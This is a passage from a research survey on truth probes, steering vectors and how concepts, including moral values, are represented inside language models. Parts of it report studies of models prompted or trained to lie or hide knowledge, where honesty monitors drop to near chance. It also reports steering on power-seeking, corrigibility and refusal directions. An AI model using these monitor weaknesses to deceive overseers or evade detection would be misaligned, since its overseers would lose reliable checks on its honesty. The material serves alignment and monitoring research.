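The formula also applies to steering. Adding 2g to the hidden state for "Paris is in Japan" gives (1, −1.2), the position of "Paris is not in Japan". Reaching "Paris is in France" requires adding 2(g + p). The general truth direction makes a good probe because it leaves out the interaction, but for the same reason it gives the wrong step for either kind of statement alone.

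Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 families. Their classifier measures the hidden state along g and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, then takes a weighted sum of the two measurements. It is therefore still a linear probe, trained so that the interaction cancels. It distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. When asked whether g might itself combine other features, Bürger agreed that they could not rule this out, but said that g also worked on new topics and new types of statement.

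*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way a model trained to predict text can come to represent truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, then tracking whether the text so far is true helps the model predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on such data developed a linear separation between true and false statements.

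### Stronger models, "and", "or" and questions

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) thought that the failure on "not" came more from the model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models of increasing ability. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

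The probes passed on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. All four kinds of probe did about equally well in the stronger models, which supports the view that the model matters more than the kind of probe. But a pass only required an AUROC above 0.5, which means that g is longer than p in the formula, though p could still be large.

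Bao and colleagues trained probes on both affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe did better than chance on both kinds of pair, although "or" pairs were harder for three of the topics.

A probe can get a perfect AUROC on these tests without distinguishing "and" from "or". Suppose each claim in a pair adds 1 to the probe's score if it is true and subtracts 1 if it is false. Two true claims then score 2, one true and one false score 0, and two false claims score −2. For "and", the true statements score 2 and the false ones 0 or less. For "or", the true statements score 0 or more and the false ones −2. The AUROC is therefore 1 in both cases. Using the same threshold for both would expose the problem, because a pair with one true claim scores 0 either way but is false with "and" and true with "or". Testing "exactly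 one of these claims is true" would also expose it, because the true statements score 0 and the false ones −2 or 2, so no threshold on the sum can separate them.

The probes also generalized to questions paired with answers. False worked examples earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seemed to assess only the last answer. In a practical test, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that a probe classified as true. Of the answers they kept, 64% were correct, compared with 55% of all the sampled answers. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, which implies that it kept about 93% of the correct ones and about 65% of the wrong ones.

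This experiment comes closer to monitoring, but it measures whether the model's answers are correct, not whether the model is honest. A model that doesn't know the answer can be wrong without lying. There may also be no common direction for the correctness of a model's own answers. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the directions differ from task to task.

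### Layers, difficulty and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for truth directions at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks ranged from simple factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", to counting cities and checking arithmetic with up to three operations. Like most truth-probe studies, this one measured the truth of statements the model read. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B.

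A probe trained on simple affirmative statements about cities classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, however, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. The relative sizes of p and g explain this. At layer 7, p accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 g was larger and p was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage of a transition across layers.

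If p represents the bare claim, we would expect this order, because the model would first represent whether Paris and France belong together and only later take account of "not". The order also suggests another explanation for the link with capability, which is that some models may have failed on negation because the chosen layer came too early. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the two components are about equal, so either could easily dominate for a given topic. Checking this explanation for the 70-billion-parameter models would require measuring g and p at each layer.

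The probes also failed on harder statements, and using a later layer did not fix this. They handled "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which is equivalent to joining two claims with "and". With five cities, a probe trained on the five-city task reached an AUROC of about 0.82, and one trained on the two-city version reached 0.57. Most of the drop came with the third city. This fits the argument about sums, because a claim that exactly two of five cities are in Germany is false if either fewer or more than two are. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three. Harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline.

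Instructions changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions from the two formats were almost at right angles. Asking for an assessment sometimes improved a probe's results. For example, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic went from weak performance to an AUROC of 0.96 when tested on simple facts. Unrelated text of the same length changed the direction less and did not produce the same improvement.

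*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that a probe's classification of a statement could shift when the statement followed a premise that supported or contradicted it. This is often reasonable, since a premise can be evidence. But a user who supplies a false premise might also change a monitor's output for the model's reply.

### From false statements to dishonest speakers

A truth probe can detect a model's lies if the model's hidden state represents them as false. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues tested this on 52 realistic scenarios in which the model produced lies after some preliminary context. They report 95% accuracy for the two-dimensional probe, compared with 79% for logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and 73% for the method of Burns and colleagues.

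The advantage did not hold in every setting. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions with known answers. The models were told to answer normally, always say "yes", or always say "no", and the forced answers separated what the model said from what was true. In Qwen3-32B, these instructions affected the two-dimensional probe much more than logistic regression. A further test used questions on which the model denied knowing about things, such as fraud, that it probably did know about. Logistic regression classified these denials as false, while the two-dimensional probe classified them as true. A probe that corrects for "not" may therefore still confuse what is true with what the model is about to say.

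Probe accuracy also depends on where the falsehood appears in a conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed true and false statements in prepared conversations, so they too measured falsehood rather than honesty. Probes trained on single statements worked well when the conversation ended with the falsehood and poorly when small talk followed it, and the two-dimensional probe had the same weakness. Ending every conversation with a request to check it for lies helped a lot. Asking the model to count letters instead helped less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending.

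*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy, a form of dishonesty in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and that probes trained on sycophancy fail to detect factual truth. Training after the initial text-prediction stage moves the two further apart. But training one probe on all the types of truthfulness together produced a direction that worked for all of them.

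A model can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably do this when prompted. A perfect truth probe would not flag these statements, because they are not false.

To measure lying properly, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. They first tested 31 models prompted to lie about trivia, using only questions each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed what their answers denied.

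The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when models were prompted to lie, and they did better on more capable models. When models were trained to lie, the same detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.65. A judge that read the model's reasoning still scored 0.82, but *Did you lie?* notes that this method had an advantage, because the researchers had used the reasoning to verify the lies.

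### Choosing statements for a monitor

Anyone building a truth monitor should train it on true and false statements of each fact, in both affirmative and negated form. With equal numbers of each, the average of the true statements minus the average of the false ones is 2g, because p cancels. They should also report the results for negated statements separately, because if one statement in ten contains a negation, a monitor that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is still 90% accurate.

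The test set should also include statements joined by "and" or "or", scored with one fixed threshold, as well as "exactly one of" statements, counts and calculations. The same facts should appear with and without instructions, after false premises, and in the middle of conversations. Since g and p change so much with depth, the builder should compare several layers on these tests instead of choosing the layer that best separates simple statements.

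Varied training data also helps. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on one task carried over poorly to others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved this, and that the variety of the data mattered more than the amount. When the hidden state already contains a usable g, the two-dimensional method corrects the error that "not" causes. It can't recover a count that the model never made, or correct a layer where the model has not yet combined "not" with the claim.

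An honesty monitor needs examples in which truth and honesty don't match. These include sincere mistakes, forced answers, flattery, true statements chosen to mislead, and lies that training has made habitual. If every dishonest example in the training data is also false and every honest one is true, the monitor can score perfectly by detecting falsehood. It would flag someone who sincerely names Sydney as Australia's capital but miss someone who names Canberra to mislead.

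## Concepts that are not one fixed direction

In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that separates true statements from false ones changes with the layer and the instructions. Researchers have found other concepts that don't fit a single fixed direction. Papers often list these cases together as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, but the cases have different consequences for vector addition.

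| How the model represents the concept | Example | Does one fixed vector change it correctly? | Can it still add to other concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In several dimensions | Place on a map | Each dimension needs its own vector | Yes |
| On a curve | Days of the week | Only from a particular starting point | Yes |
| Along a direction that varies with the input | Accepting correction, in some data | Only for similar inputs | Not to whatever makes the direction vary |
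| By the length of a vector | Position in a sequence | No, because the change is a multiplication | Not to the concept whose vector it stretches |

### Concepts with several dimensions

A concept can take up two dimensions without being curved. A model that tracks a city's location needs a latitude and a longitude, and it can have a direction for each. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, exclude such cases because they are just sums of simpler concepts. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and are both nonzero at most points. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a first coordinate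 of 1 forces the second to be 0.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible representations by grouping the vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examining what each group represented. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order on a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for calendar arithmetic.

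Despite these circles, Engels and colleagues kept the claim that hidden states add. They proposed that

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each f is a short list of numbers, such as a day's two coordinates on its circle, and each V places that list in its own part of the space of hidden states, nearly perpendicular to the others. Changing Monday to Tuesday then changes h by V₁(f₁(Tuesday) − f₁(Monday)), whatever the values of the other concepts, so the interaction term is zero.

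Refusal is closer to the value concepts. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions a researcher needs to make a model refuse and to stop it from refusing. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions did not reliably capture the behavior. There may therefore be no single refusal direction, and adding refusal to honesty could give different results depending on which working direction a researcher chose.

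### Circles and spirals

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday both have length 0.87, but they point in nearly opposite directions, 154 degrees apart. The seven steps between consecutive days form a closed loop, so they sum to zero. A researcher who computed a vector for "one day later" as a difference in means over the whole week would get the zero vector.

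Adding the vector "Thursday minus Monday" to Monday gives Thursday. But adding it to Wednesday gives a point roughly in the direction of Thursday, not Saturday, and about 2.5 times as far from the center as any day. The vector therefore works better for changing a day to Thursday than for moving it three days forward.

Lee and colleagues list several models, including Llama 3 8B, that represent numbers on a spiral when adding two-digit numbers. A spiral combines a circle with a straight axis, so only some additions move every number by the same vector. If one turn covers ten numbers, adding 10 moves every number the same distance along the axis. Adding 5 also moves a number half a turn around the circle, so the step from 20 to 25 crosses the circle in the opposite direction from the step from 25 to 30.

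### Straight and curved paths between values

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works better along the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", along with others about months, letters and ages. They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, then fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.999. Straight-line distances between the hidden states agreed less well with distances along the output curve, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.89.

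They then moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line. Moving along the straight line amounts to adding a difference in means at increasing strength. On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer.

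If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center. It is 0.81 from the nearest day and 1.22 from the farthest, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distances from the curve of normal outputs over the whole path. A total of zero would mean every output lay on the curve.

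| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path did 2.8 times better on average. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would make the outputs follow the curve of normal outputs. The resulting paths were much closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, which is good evidence that the curve plays a role in the model's computation and is not just a by-product of the fitting.

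However, the two paths start and end at the same points, so these results concern only the points in between. The curve is useful when a researcher wants an intermediate value, but turning Monday into Thursday only requires adding the full difference between them.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues found more support for addition. They taught the model a 5-by-5 grid of words by filling the prompt with a random walk between neighboring words, then fitted a surface to the hidden states and steered along it. Moving along one dimension of the surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Row and column therefore combined almost additively in the surface's coordinates, although steering in a straight line through the hidden states still produced jumps. Whether the parts add depends on the scale used, as it does with probabilities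 and log-odds.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through the seven days of the week includes points between the days, and the model may not use any of them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve but steered at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The outputs changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 had a smoother effect, but by then the model is close to predicting its next word.

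They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the hidden state at layer 28. Earlier work had found that hidden states from ordinary text tend to lie where the model is least sensitive to such changes. On the weekday circle, sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and higher between them. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

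Time of day is a natural candidate for what the space between two days might represent. Engels and colleagues found that early times move a day's hidden state towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while adding a vector of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

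This result supports addition, because 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. The hour and the day are therefore close to being separate parts of a sum. Gupta and colleagues also took web text that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the context shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle. A concept can therefore be curved, or a set of separate points, and still add to its context.

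### Length instead of direction

Lee and colleagues also list a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. Its hidden states for different positions lie on nested shells, like the layers of an onion, and the distance from the center indicates the position.

Suppose the direction of a token's vector identifies the word, and the vector's length is 4 in first position and 2 in second. Moving "honest" from first to second position might change its vector from (4, 0) to (2, 0), which means adding (−2, 0). Moving "harsh" the same way changes its vector from (0, 4) to (0, 2), which means adding (0, −2). Halving the vector works for both words, but no single vector can be added to make both changes. Cliff's multiplying adverbs cause the same problem for addition.

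Transformers are less suited to encoding information in the hidden state's overall length, because rescaling at each layer removes that length. The rescaling preserves the size of one component relative to the others, and Gupta and colleagues found that models may use this relative size to represent uncertainty. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the degree of uncertainty moved the hidden state mainly toward or away from the centre of the circle on which the days are arranged, rather than around the circle from one day to the other.

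If uncertainty shortens the vector for a day of the week, the change points in a different direction for each day, and the changes average to zero over the week. Doubt about someone's character could work the same way, because "allegedly" seems to weaken both "honest" and "dishonest", much as modal verbs weaken both positive and negative words.

### From weekdays to values

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves using the order of days and numbers, which is known in advance. They had not tested refusal, sycophancy or persuasion. Nobody has a comparable ordering for fairness, though one psychological theory arranges human values in a circle.

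In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, nearly all the curved or magnitude-coded concepts are sequences or cycles, such as numbers, months and the periodic table. The concepts with straight directions include sentiment, truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy and political perspective. The circular representation of weekdays is therefore weak evidence against a direction for honesty. However, researchers are more likely to look for a circle where they expect one, and even a good probe for honesty wouldn't show that the path from dishonest to honest is straight.

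Value concepts also come in degrees, and a model's representations of these degrees can follow a curve. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted text-to-image models for five degrees of each attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The representations of the intermediate degrees did not lie on the line between the two extremes. When the researchers steered along a straight line with increasing strength, the image at first kept its original attribute and then jumped to the target.

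Their alternative describes a concept by a curve γ(z), which gives a point in the space of hidden states for each degree z. To raise the degree by α, they add

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

to the hidden state. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the difference is αw, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. Otherwise, the vector depends on the starting degree, so the method has to estimate z first. On the image model FLUX.1-schnell, it improved a score for how well the change in the image matched the change in the text from 0.108 to 0.170.

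Criticism might follow a similar curve. Blunt feedback can be more direct than either tactful or cruel feedback, so it is not just a mixture of the two. Adding half of a vector computed from tactful and cruel examples could therefore fail to make feedback blunt at all. If degrees of harshness are separate states, like the weekdays, half the vector might have almost no effect.

### Directions that depend on the input

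*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests curved steering on behaviors related to alignment, including power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The method works as if each hidden state had extra coordinates for products of the original ones. It takes a straight step in this larger space, then converts the result back into an ordinary hidden state. The same straight step can change the hidden state by a different direction and length depending on where it starts.

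They compared this with a difference in means on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table show the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behavior. The last four show the increase in a score from 0 to 100 that another language model gave to free-form answers.

| Target | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
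|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |

Curved steering did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, straight steering did better in five, and one was a tie. Curved steering's advantage was clearest on the multiple-choice behaviors, where it did better in seven of eight comparisons. Some of the gap on Phi may come from steering strength, because straight steering hardly affected any of the four behaviors there, and a step of one unit in the larger space can be much longer than one unit in the hidden state.

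To find out why curved steering helps, Raval and colleagues sorted the hidden states for non-corrigible answers into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. The cluster vectors pointed well away from the overall vector and formed distinct groups. A single vector is therefore a compromise between several directions and might not work well for any cluster.

But this analysis used Llama's data for corrigibility, the one multiple-choice behavior on which straight steering beat curved steering, by 21 points to 17. Variation in the local directions therefore doesn't guarantee that following them will help. Raval and colleagues also noticed that for the other three behaviors, curved steering tended to take longer steps where the two answers' hidden states were further apart, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility, it tended to take shorter steps there, with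 a correlation of −0.42. They suggest checking this correlation before choosing a method, although four behaviors are too few to show that the check is reliable.

### Predicting which steering vectors fail

Braun looked for warning signs in the data used to produce a steering vector. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one behavior. One set tested for short-sightedness by offering $10 now or $100 in a week. For each set, Braun computed a vector from 250 questions by averaging the differences between the hidden states for the answers with and without the behavior. Braun then tested whether adding the vector raised the log-odds of the answer showing the behavior on 500 other questions.

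On average, steering made the model more likely to show the target behavior, but it made the behavior less likely on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the format of the prompts that produced the vector. This share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviors, so at the upper end steering reduced the behavior about as often as it increased it.

Two measurements predicted the failures. The first was how closely the differences for individual questions agreed in direction with their average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable, because the parts that point in different directions cancel in the average. If the individual differences have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the average vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

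The other predictor was how well the average vector separates the two groups of answers, measured as the gap between the group averages along the vector divided by the spread within the groups. When the groups overlapped heavily, steering had smaller effects and more often shifted behavior in the wrong direction.

However, the individual differences can disagree even when a concept adds perfectly. In these questions, the answer with the behavior is sometimes A and sometimes B. Suppose the behavior contributes (1, 0) to the hidden state and the change from A to B contributes (0, 2). The difference is then (1, 2) when the matching answer is B and (1, −2) when it is A. Each is 2.2 times as long as their average, (1, 0), and 63 degrees away from it, yet that average is exactly the behavior's direction. The letters could also produce clusters with different steering vectors, as in the corrigibility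 data. A researcher could check for this by computing a separate vector for each letter order and seeing whether their differences cancel.

This can't be the whole explanation of Braun's results, because a vector that correctly isolated the behavior should not fail so often. Braun's explanation is that some behaviors have no single direction that works for all inputs. The evidence is a correlation from one layer of one model, and it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the hidden state or in how later layers respond to the added vector.

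Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples, and got quite different vectors for the same behavior, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The vectors performed about equally well overall, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. For individual questions, success with one format was a much weaker predictor of success with another.

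### Is there enough room for straight directions?

The exceptions might arise because models have too few perpendicular directions to give each concept its own. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so it has at most 4,096 such directions, and people use far more concepts than that. A model might then have to store many concepts nonlinearly.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that this does not follow. They assume that a hidden state is a sum of concept vectors and that a linear probe has to recover the value of each concept. If there are m concepts and at most k of them are active at once, it is enough for the hidden state to have a number of dimensions proportional to

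k² log m

Squaring the number of concepts only doubles this, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

The proof gives each concept a random vector of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so every pair can have a dot product below ε/k, where k is the maximum number of concepts active at once and ε is the error we accept. When a probe reads one concept, each other active concept changes the reading by less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε.

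The limit on active concepts is stricter. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the formula in the proof guarantees an error below 0.5 only if no more than about four are active at once. A real model could represent more active concepts than this worst-case guarantee allows, because disturbances from different concepts will usually cancel in part. But Garg and colleagues also proved that linear probes can't do much better in the worst case, since the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k², where k is the number of active concepts. A nonlinear way of reading the hidden state needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, where m is the total number of concepts.

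The theorem shows that addition could work for a huge number of concepts, so lack of room is not an argument against it. But the theorem doesn't show that language models use addition, and honesty and harshness could still interact.

The paper also explains why the best vector for reading a concept may be the wrong one to add. Suppose a model represents honesty by (1, 0) and tact by (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap, so a probe for honesty has to cancel the contribution from tact. The weights (1, −0.75) do this, giving 1 for honesty and 0 for tact. A probe for tact can use the weights (0, 1.25), which give 0 for honesty and 1 for tact.

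Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the honesty reading by 1 and leaves the tact reading unchanged. Adding the honesty probe's weights instead raises the honesty reading by 1.56 but lowers the tact reading by 0.94. A researcher who steered with the probe's weights would make the model less tactful and might conclude that honesty and tact conflict, even though they add perfectly in this example.

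## How moral and value concepts are laid out inside models

If the vectors for honesty and tact overlap, steering with one can change the reading for the other even when the two concepts add perfectly. Value vectors might well overlap, because words like "honest", "fair" and "kind" all express approval, even though they describe different things. If a model represents approval the same way in each case, all three vectors will contain it, and their sum will contain it three times.

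### One pathway for many verdicts

Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong". The parts of the model that produce this answer might deal with morality in particular, with judgments by any standard, or only with the word "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

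They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words, one better than the other. Some pairs involve a moral standard, some another kind of norm, and the rest don't involve anyone's conduct.

| Standard | Example (better / worse wording) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
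| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| None | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and what kind of standard applied, which left 227 pairs. On a 0-to-3 scale of how moral the difference was, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

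Each phrase appeared in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". The model's score for a phrase was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The gap between the scores of a phrase's better and worse versions shows how strongly the model's predictions favor the better one.

To find the attention heads responsible, Liga and colleagues ran each model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much the score changed. They then divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. Without this step, almost every head would have seemed specialized for moral content, because nearly all had larger effects on moral pairs than on the neutral pairs in an earlier data set.

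In that earlier data set, ten heads in each model had also seemed specialized for morality, but on the new pairs they were not. When the prompt included "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs (0.90) but still four to five times that of ten random heads, so they were not just responding to "morally".

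The researchers then disabled the ten heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The table shows the median share by which this reduced the models' preference for the better version. Some rows use log-odds and others use probabilities, so the useful comparison is between the two columns within each row.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, then "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
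| Phrase, then "is" | 18% | 21% |
| Phrase, then "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| Question asking whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| Choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% |

The heads also mattered for text the researchers had not written. They took 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half acceptable (training a dog to shake hands) and half unacceptable (smothering a baby). Disabling the ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference in score between the two halves, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

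These heads may handle more than norms. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt did not contain "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms.

The evidence is weaker for choices. When the models had to pick between options A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only about half of them. The pathway may therefore have more to do with producing words of praise and blame than with preferring one action to another. The experiments also used short English phrases rather than conversations, so they don't show whether the same heads matter when a model gives advice.

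### Adding the verdict more than once

Liga and colleagues also computed a verdict direction, the difference in means between the better and the worse versions. The direction from moral pairs was similar to the one from pairs about other norms, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94. Adding the direction from the other norms moved moral, non-moral and descriptive judgments alike in all 14 models.

Steering with a direction for "good" raised the scores of both versions of a pair, by 40% to 240% of the gap between them. Above 100%, a model rates mocking a child more favorably than it originally rated comforting the child. A researcher who uses this direction to make a model behave better might instead make it approve of worse behavior.

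The shared verdict also complicates adding one value to another. Suppose the first number in a vector represents approval, the second what is specific to honesty, and the third what is specific to kindness. If the honesty vector is (3, 1, 0) and the kindness vector is (3, 0, 1), their cosine is 0.9 and their sum is (6, 1, 1). The sum has twice as much approval as either vector, but only as much honesty as the honesty vector and as much kindness as the kindness vector. Halving the steering strength brings approval back to 3 but leaves only 0.5 each of honesty and kindness. With ten such values, keeping approval at 3 would leave 0.1 of each.

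Whether the sum (6, 1, 1) is wrong depends on how the model represents a reply that is both honest and kind. If the model represents approval only once, the reply is at (3, 1, 1), and with a neutral reply at (0, 0, 0) the interaction term is (−3, 0, 0). The researcher could still use addition by first separating approval from the honesty and kindness vectors, then adding it once or leaving it out. The example is invented, and Liga and colleagues compared kinds of norm rather than individual values such as honesty, so the size of the shared part in an honesty vector is still an open question.

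### Knowing that a matter is moral

The models can distinguish moral matters from others. Given five example sentences and a phrase to complete, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This information had only a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues found a direction associated with words such as "morality" and either removed it from the hidden state or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, this reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

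If being a moral matter simply added a fixed amount to a phrase's score, removing it would change both versions' scores equally and leave the gap between them the same. The small reduction in the gap may therefore mean that the model gives a verdict more weight when the matter is moral, which would be an interaction. But the gap could also shrink without an interaction if mocking a child registers as more of a moral matter than comforting a child, or because the scores are probabilities.

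Liga and colleagues computed a direction for moral subject matter by subtracting the average hidden state for phrases about other norms from the average for moral phrases. Adding this direction made all 14 models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it also lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase. "More moral" can mean that morality is more at stake or that the conduct is better, and a vector for the first meaning won't produce the second.

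Sparse autoencoders did not isolate morality any better. The features that best separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". When neutral phrases, such as the one about the harvest, ended in "is morally", these features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. They were nearly inactive for moral phrases without the word. A researcher who used one of these features as a "morality" vector would probably be steering the model toward the word "morally" rather than the concept.

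### Moral foundations and their parts

A model that represents a matter as moral may also represent what kind of moral matter it is. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for these five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

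For each foundation, they computed the difference in means between about 200 short scenarios that involve it and about 200 that involve breaches of convention. Both sets had the same format and described bad conduct, so the subtraction probably cancels much of the disapproval they share. The remaining vector should represent the kind of concern more than the approval or disapproval.

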